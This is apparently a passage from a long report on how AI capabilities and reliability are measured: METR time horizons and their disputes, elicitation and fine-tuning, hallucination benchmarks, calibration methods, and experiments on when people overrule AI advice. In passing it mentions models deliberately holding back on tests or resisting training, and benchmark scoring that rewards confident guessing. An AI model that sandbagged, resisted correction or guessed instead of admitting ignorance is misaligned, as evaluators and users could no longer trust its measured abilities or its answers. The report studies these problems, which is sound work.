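| Tasks left out of the assessor's training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings have the clearest advantage in the bottom row, which is closest to what a user faces. Training the assessor took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for Llama. Its estimates were also well calibrated, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

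But an AUROC of 0.75 means the assessor ranks one pair in four in the wrong order. Its accuracy also fell most on reasoning models, which now lead the field. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

One reason is that the collection had too few questions hard enough for o1, which answered 84% of them. An assessor can't learn a model's limits from questions that seldom reach them. Today's models are much stronger, so testers would need harder questions and scales that go beyond 5, which Zhou and colleagues propose to add. The study also used only written questions, and few involved acting over many steps as an agent does.

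### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR rates tasks on a single scale, the time a skilled person takes to complete them. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Each AI agent then attempts each task six times.

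METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it turns the results into a *time horizon*. METR fits the same S-shaped curve as Zhou and colleagues, but with the logarithm of the task's length as the demand. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five. Neither is the time a model can work alone, since agents usually finish much faster than people do. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the chance of success p follows

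p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

where b sets the steepness of the curve. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform*. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so 4 = (137/25)^b, which makes b about 0.81.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a much longer 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Suppose its curve is as steep as GPT-5's, and that someone wants a program an engineer would need eight hours to write. Then

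p / (1 − p) = (12 / 8)^0.81 ≈ 1.4

and p is about 58%. With a horizon of 5.3 hours the prediction would be 42%, and with 66 hours it would be 85%. That range is too wide to settle whether to give the model the job.

METR's tasks became too short for newer models. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The trend gives a rough estimate of the best models' current horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. From 12 hours in February 2026, horizons would reach 32 hours by December at the slower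 rate and 68 hours at the faster one.

### Disputes over the time horizon

The shortage of long tasks makes the horizons sensitive to a few results. *how to game the metr plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could lengthen a model's horizon, even unintentionally, by training it on similar problems. METR later enlarged the collection but acknowledged that it still contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete (METR, 2026).

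Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In March 2026, METR found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The human times are another source of error, because METR ignores failed human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. An error that lengthens every horizon by the same proportion does not affect how fast they grow, so METR's graph is better evidence of the pace of progress than of what a particular model can do.

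Another objection is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. They are self-contained and precisely specified, and a computer can grade the results. The people METR hires don't know the project beforehand, so a task's length is the time a newcomer would need, not the time needed by someone who works on that code every day. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and they also did worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

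Horizons in other fields can be far shorter. METR (2026), a note on the method's limits by one of its main authors, gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was only about two minutes. METR rejects the idea that its graph shows AI may soon replace much of the office workforce, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the graph to suggest this.

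METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a program can check its answers, but this is much harder when success depends on judgement. Whether a program could check the result may therefore be as useful for predicting failure as the task's length.

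A task's length alone isn't enough to predict whether a model will fail it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The overall success rate, near 50%, doesn't show this split. Demand ratings are one way to find out what the tasks it always failed had in common.

### Small errors over many steps

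An agent that writes a large program takes many steps, and one uncorrected mistake may ruin the result. If it gets each step right with probability q, and the steps are independent, it gets through n steps with probability qⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 20 steps

0.99²⁰ = 0.82

or 82% of the time, and 100 steps only 37% of the time. Testers who checked single steps would see an agent that is nearly always right.

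Agents can do better if they catch their own mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them would fail at 0.1% of steps, and would complete a 20-step task 98% of the time. How many mistakes it catches depends partly on whether it is less confident when it is wrong.

A model's 80% horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. If slips were the only cause of failure and were equally likely at every moment, the 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but METR's fitted curve gave 25 minutes. GPT-5 may have failed some short tasks because they needed something it could not do at all. But another reasonable curve might double the 80% horizon, so the data can't rule out that slips at a constant rate caused all the failures.

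Some work is worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. GPT-5's curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but this estimate relies on extending the curve well beyond what the data can support. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If the testers' errors made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

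### What a failed test shows

All these measurements depend on *elicitation*, which is the prompting, tools or extra training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. For example, in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the perfect score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, so which of the two models ranks higher depends on the setup.

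If a model completes a task without cheating or remembering the answer, it can do the task. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the prompt may have been unclear, a tool may have broken, or the model may have run out of tokens or held back on purpose.

A model can also fail repeatedly by chance at a task it sometimes completes. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average has a 53% chance of failing all six of METR's attempts. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, six failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 39%.

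METR tries to rule out some of the other causes of failure before it measures a model's ability. It runs the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that gives the model its tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then scores the model on a separate, larger set of tasks, so that the adjustments can't be tailored to the test. Afterwards, reviewers check whether the model had enough tokens and whether any of its successes came from exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

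*Fine-tuning*, or further training on the task itself, is a more thorough way to look for the limit of what a model can do. Testers might train the model on a few hundred worked solutions, or reward it for correct answers, and then give it new problems of the same kind. If its score jumps after a little training, the model probably already had most of the ability but wasn't using it, because a few hundred examples are unlikely to teach a hard skill from nothing. If it still fails after long training by several methods, there is much stronger evidence that it can't do the task.

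The result is still not a strict upper limit. Better tools or a different training method might succeed, and a model could in principle resist the training. Testers also need access to the model's weights or its developer's training service, and enough correct examples, which are scarce for tasks near the limit of what anyone can do. Long training may teach the model a skill it did not have, which is also useful to know if the weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can train it the same way.

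### Forecasting from training compute

Developers would like to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. They can predict one thing fairly well, which is the model's loss, its average error in predicting text. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes how loss falls along a power law as developers use more *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in training:

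L = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If α were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by about 11%.

However, loss is an imperfect predictor of success on tasks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems.

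oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scores 137, below o3's 149. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with similar losses scored 130, 133 and 140. A forecast from loss alone would have missed most of these differences, and the index is itself an average over many tasks.

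Compute is an even less direct guide than loss. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated their compute. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). One reply there points out that it covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more. Outsiders who forecast Claude's abilities from its compute would probably have used the wrong amount of compute and a relationship between compute and capability that better algorithms had already changed.

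### How quickly a record goes out of date

Even people who follow these measurements closely have trouble predicting them. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, Cotra called the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

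AI agents' success rate on paid work can change a lot in a year. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

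Compounding may partly explain such a sudden rise. Suppose every project had 20 steps, all of which had to go right. The scores would then imply that the best agent got 83% of steps right in 2025 and 96% in 2026. The error rate per step would have fallen about fourfold, while the number of successful projects rose more than sixteenfold. To succeed on 90% of projects, an agent would have to get 99.5% of steps right.

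A company that tried AI agents on its freelance projects in October 2025 could reasonably have concluded that they nearly always failed. By November 2026, a new model would have succeeded on about two in five of those projects, if they were like the ones in the index. The company could find out which ones only by testing the model on its own work. Even with tasks already prepared, METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a company that takes three months to test a model may finish after the next one has come out.

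## Whether a language model's confidence shows when it is wrong

A company with no time to test a new model on all its work could still use it fairly safely if the model were less confident in its wrong answers. Staff could accept the confident answers and check the rest. They can gauge confidence by whether the model states a low percentage, declines to answer, or gives different answers when someone repeats the question. Software can also read the probability the model assigned to the words it wrote. These signals can be used without knowing how the model works, but they help only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

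### A test that lets models decline

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published a test of whether models decline to answer when they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions, which an AI agent wrote from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has one short, exact answer that only an expert is likely to know. The model being tested has no search engine or other tools. Its instructions ask it to say when it doesn't know an answer, because that is better than giving a wrong one.

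One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A second language model does the grading, and it would mark "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four groups, starting with the correct ones, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

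hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer or answered only partially. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false.

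In the first results, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 tied for the best accuracy, 39%, at its high effort setting, which lets it reason longer before answering. But its hallucination rate was 81%, so it usually guessed when it didn't know.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy or were already public, and corrected faulty ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, all private. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% on the old questions (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and 4% on the new ones, so the rate evidently depends on the questions as well as the model.

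### Why a low rate is not high accuracy

Leading models' hallucination rates differ widely on the new version. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The rates in the table, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), range from 4% to 50%. The table converts the published percentages into results per 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy, about 65%, is calculated from its net score and hallucination rate.

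| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 650 | 175 | 175 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 580 | 46 | 374 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 480 | 21 | 499 | 46 |

Argon has by far the lowest rate, but also the fewest right answers. When it answers, it is right about 96% of the time, compared with 93% for Carbon and 79% for Opus. Opus gives 170 more right answers than Argon, but also about 154 more wrong ones. Someone who checks every answer may well prefer Opus, while Argon is safer for answers that nobody will check.

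GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, so it was presumably at least as accurate as Opus. If so, Astra gave wrong answers to at most about 21% of all the questions, which sounds much better than 59%.

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 on the first version of the test. A low hallucination rate also doesn't guarantee that the answers a model does give are reliable. On that version, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, far below GPT-5's 81%, but its accuracy was only 16%. Haiku declined far more often than GPT-5, but the answers it gave were no more reliable. Of its answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 42% were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's.

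Developers also use "hallucination rate" for other measures, so readers need to know both the formula and the questions to interpret a reported rate. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's rate as 4.2% and, hours later, as 2%. On AA-Omniscience, the model's rate was about 50%.

### Measuring calibration

Whether a model answers or declines shows only whether its confidence is above or below some cut-off. If the model also states its confidence in each answer as a percentage, testers can measure its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

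Researchers sort a model's answers into groups, or *bins*, by confidence and work out the accuracy in each. A *reliability diagram* plots the results, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Points below the diagonal mean the model is overconfident.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

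ECE = sum over bins of (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers:

| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 65% | 20 | 55% | 12 | 60% | 5 points |
| 65% to 85% | 30 | 75% | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 85% to 100% | 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

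ECE = 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 10 percentage points

The model's average confidence is 81% and its overall accuracy is 73%, a difference of only 8 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is higher than that because underconfidence in the first bin can't cancel out overconfidence in the others.

The diagram is more useful than the single number for deciding which answers to check. Ten of the model's 27 mistakes are in the top bin. A user who checked every answer with confidence below 85% would check half the answers and still miss those ten.

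A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model gave every answer a confidence of 73%, equal to its overall accuracy, its ECE would be zero. Testers therefore also need a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, such as the AUROC. Small bins are also noisy. With 20 answers, the accuracy in a bin has a standard error of about 11 points, so the 5-point gap in the first row could easily be chance.

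### What training does to confidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. Models could also propose an answer and then estimate, with some success, the probability that it was true. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before attempting it. This worked well on familiar kinds of question and partly carried over to new kinds, though the predicted probabilities were less reliable there.

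A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that further training could damage this ability. GPT-4's ECE on multiple-choice questions was about 0.7 percentage points when it had learned only to predict text, and about 7.4 points after it was also trained to produce answers that people rate highly.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce calibrated models. The less probability the model gave to the text that came next, the more it is penalized. If it gave too much probability to a whole group of statements, scaling that probability down would improve its score, and training would normally make such a simple improvement. Later training rewards something else, such as human approval, which removes this pressure toward calibration.

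Even a model that has kept its calibration is calibrated to its training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, counts as a fact any statement that the source of the training documents could contain, whether or not it is true. If thousands of web pages repeat a misconception, a model may give it a high probability, and users will not be able to tell from the model's confidence that it is wrong.

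Later results suggest that a model's caution depends heavily on how developers train it. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were generally more accurate but did not consistently guess less. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 scored within a point of each other on Artificial Analysis' index of general capability, but one had a hallucination rate of 11% and the other 50%, a difference that capability alone can't explain.

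### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model trained only on that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of the share missing from the text.

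This explains why a model lacks some facts, but not why it makes up answers instead of admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues attribute that to how models are tested. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 70 questions out of 100, and each has a 10% chance of guessing any other answer correctly. If the first model declines to answer the remaining 30 questions and the second guesses, the first will score 70 and the second will score about 73 while making about 27 false statements. Most leaderboards would rank the second model higher, so developers who train their models to do well on such tests will get models that guess.

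Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They therefore doubt that adding a few hallucination tests will change much while the main benchmarks reward hallucinating.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points, and declining earns nothing, a model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

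p − (1 − p) × k

points from answering. This is more than zero when p / (1 − p) is greater than k. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the tester sets

k = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure has an expected gain of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 70% sure has an expected loss of 0.2 points. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. Ordinary scoring has no penalty, so even a wild guess is worth making.

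Testers could then ask the same questions with different values of the threshold t. A well-calibrated model would answer fewer questions as t rose, and at t = 0.9 it should be right on at least 90% of those it answered. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. Testers can check it from the model's answers alone, without asking the model to state a percentage.

AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, but its instructions don't mention either number. Its hallucination rate is therefore partly a measure of how cautious a model is. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might be 95% sure of each of its answers to 100 questions and 60% sure of each of its answers to another 100. If it answers whenever it is more than 50% sure, it gets 155 right and 45 wrong, never declines, and has a hallucination rate of 100%. If it answers only when it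 is more than 80% sure, it gets 95 right and 5 wrong, declines 100, and has a rate of 5%. The rates differ only because the threshold changed, since the model is equally well calibrated in both cases.

A penalty for wrong answers can change when a model answers, but a model that is 95% sure of a false answer will still give it. Penalties also don't suit every task. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that models should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in tasks such as programming. Kalai and colleagues would add explicit penalties to SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. That seems right when someone has to read and reject bad code, but less so when automatic tests can easily catch it.

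Leaderboards have begun to reward models for avoiding hallucinations, though only slightly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's general index gives 5% of its weight to avoiding hallucinations on AA-Omniscience and 10% to accuracy on the same questions.

### Temperature scaling

If a model is overconfident by a fairly constant amount, its operator can correct the percentages without retraining it. When a model chooses among fixed options, it computes a score z for each one and converts the scores into probabilities. *Temperature scaling* divides every score by the same number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

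probability of option j = e^(z(j)/T) / sum over all options of e^(z/T)

Setting T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With two options whose scores are 3 and 1, the model gives the first one a probability of 88% when T is 1, and 73% when T is 2. The first option is still the most probable, so accuracy stays the same. To choose T, the operator collects questions with known answers that the model didn't train on, and finds the value that makes the probabilities fit those answers best.

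Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that adjusting this one number often removed most of the overconfidence of image-recognition networks. But the adjustment can't make a model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It also can't fix the model in the table above, which was underconfident on its most doubtful answers and overconfident on the rest. Raising T lowers confidence everywhere, so it would make the underconfidence worse.

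The right T depends on the questions used to choose it. Suppose an operator chose T = 2 because the model was right on 73% of questions like the one in the example. On a new kind of question with the same scores, the model might be right only 55% of the time, but the screen would still show 73%. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) by giving models increasingly distorted images and other unfamiliar inputs. Calibration worsened as the inputs moved further from the training data, and temperature scaling did not prevent it.

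The method also needs the model's scores, which a company may not have if it uses the model through a chat window. Open-ended answers are even harder to handle, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways and its probability is split among the phrasings.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of a percentage, with a guarantee of how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose an operator wants the set to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, and has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each question, the operator calculates

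s = 1 − probability the model gave to the right answer

A high s means that the model gave the right answer a low probability. The operator then sorts the 99 values and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 0.85. For a new question, the set includes every option with an s of 0.85 or less, meaning every option the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

The guarantee depends on the new question coming from the same source as the other 99. Its s is then equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when the operator sorts all 100 values, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right answer is in the set. In general, with n questions and an acceptable miss rate of α, the operator takes the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

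This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A poor model's sets still contain the correct answer 90% of the time, but they are larger. The size of a set therefore shows how far the model has narrowed down the options. A set with one option is a definite answer, and a set with all four amounts to declining to answer.

The argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the 100 questions would be equally likely to arrive in any order. Random samples from one unchanging source satisfy this. The 90% is an average over questions and over the samples an operator might have drawn. With a sample of 99 questions, the true figure for any one threshold will typically be within about three points of 90%.

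An average over questions can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 90% of the sample questions are easy and 10% are hard, and that the sets contain the right answer for 96% of the easy ones and 36% of the hard ones:

0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 36% = 90%

The guarantee holds, but it offers little assurance to someone with a hard question. If users start asking equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the sets will contain the right answer only 66% of the time, and nothing on the screen will show that the guarantee no longer holds. An operator who can recognise hard questions in advance can set a separate threshold for them. If the questions are of a new kind, the operator needs a new sample of them with known answers.

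### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 on arithmetic questions to state confidence levels that matched its success rate on each type of question. Its percentages remained moderately well calibrated on other kinds of arithmetic.

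Mehul Damani and colleagues built confidence into the reward for reinforcement learning in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their model states a confidence q with each answer and earns

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A confident mistake, with q = 1, earns −1, while a mistake with q = 0 costs nothing. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

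p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

which is highest when q equals p. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of success. At that point the expected reward is p², so the model still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while theirs made it much better without reducing accuracy. The improvement also appeared on kinds of task that the training had not included.

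Temperature scaling and conformal prediction give a model no way to detect that a question is unfamiliar. A model trained with a reward for honest confidence might detect this and lower its confidence. No theorem guarantees that it will, because honest confidence maximizes the expected reward only on the questions used in training. A model can learn to state 90% confidence on arithmetic because it is usually right, and continue to do so on problems it has never managed to solve.

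Operators can find out whether a model's confidence percentages are accurate by testing them on their own work. If an operator checks 400 answers to which the model gave 90% confidence, the share that are right will be within about three percentage points of the model's true accuracy on such answers. The operator has to check another 400 whenever the model or the kind of work changes. This test doesn't show whether staff will respond sensibly to the percentages.

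## Experiments on what helps people know when to overrule a system

Operators who work with an imperfect system need to accept its advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Doing only one of these is easy. Someone who accepts everything never rejects good advice, and someone who ignores the system never follows bad advice. To see what it takes to do both, suppose that a system is right in a share a of cases, and that its operator accepts a share A of its right answers and corrects a share C of its wrong ones. Together they are right in a share

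a × A + (1 − a) × C

of cases. This is higher than the system's own accuracy, a, only if

C / (1 − A) > a / (1 − a)

For a system that is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 9. An operator who wrongly rejects 5% of its good answers then has to correct more than 45% of its mistakes to improve accuracy. As the system gets better, the operator has to know more exactly where it fails. If the system is right 99% of the time, an operator who wrongly rejects 1% of its good answers has to correct more than 99% of its mistakes to improve accuracy.

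### Learning a system's errors from experience

A system's *error boundary* separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can learn this boundary by using a system. Paid online workers played a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI judged whether each one was defective. A worker who accepted the AI's judgement gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The workers had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could score well only by learning when the AI failed.

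Marvin's mistakes followed a rule that the workers didn't know, such as always being wrong about small circles. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour made no difference. On average, workers' choices got closer to the best possible ones as the game went on. Workers did worse when the rule had two parts, such as Marvin being wrong about both red squares and small circles, and generally when the objects had more features.

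The researchers then made the rule less strict. When Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects the rule covered and right about all others, workers still learned whom to trust and when, but more slowly. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects the rule covered and also 15% of the others, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed near 50%.

Part of that last result may come from the payments. Accepting Marvin's judgement on an object outside the rule earned, on average,

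0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent

instead of the 4 cents it earned when Marvin was always right about such objects, so workers had little reason to learn the rule. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, to remove careless ones, which probably makes people look like better learners than they are. Still, most real systems make some mistakes on every kind of case, and the experiment suggests that people find such errors much harder to learn.

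### How a more accurate update can hurt

*Beyond Accuracy* also describes a companion study by the same researchers, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, on what happens when a new version of a system makes different mistakes. They measured an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They found that a more accurate version with low compatibility can make the human-AI team perform worse, because people keep trusting it where the old version was reliable.

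Some invented numbers for the assembly-line game show how this happens. Suppose Marvin is wrong about small circles, which make up 20% of the objects, and a worker has learned to reject its advice on them. The worker earns 4 cents on each of the other 80%, or 3.2 cents per object on average. An update then fixes the small circles but makes Marvin wrong about large squares, which are 10% of the objects. Marvin's accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%. But the worker still rejects its advice on small circles and accepts it on large squares, so average earnings fall to

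0.70 × 4 − 0.10 × 16 = 1.2 cents

per object. They would rise to 3.6 cents if the worker learned the new rule, but by then there may be another update.

Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers train new versions with an extra penalty for mistakes on cases the old version got right, though this may sacrifice some accuracy. An easier but partial remedy would be to test each update before release and tell operators which kinds of case the new version handles worse.

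### Explanations make people agree more

If operators can't learn a system's errors from experience, explaining each answer might help them notice the wrong ones. Many studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one of them, people working alone put 65% of cases in the right income category, the AI got 75% right, and people with the AI's help got 73%. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them spot the AI's mistakes.

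They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had around 100 in each version of the experiment. Participants either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who received its advice also saw how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

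On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, more often than either people or the AI alone. With explanations added, accuracy was 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on this task or the other two.

This average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, performance when the AI was wrong was 5% better with explanations. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less.

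The researchers also tried giving people arguments for the AI's top two answers whenever it was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but they still had to work out the right answer, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

Newer experiments have found similar results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice based on several kinds of data. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they corrected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this difference could be due to chance. Its authors warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. By the inequality above, people with these rates would be more accurate than the AI only if it were right less than about 57% of the time without explanations, or 60% with them.

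The content of an explanation seems to matter, however. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which a language model's explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions give readers something to check, which a fluent argument for a wrong answer may not.

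### When people and AI beat the better of the two

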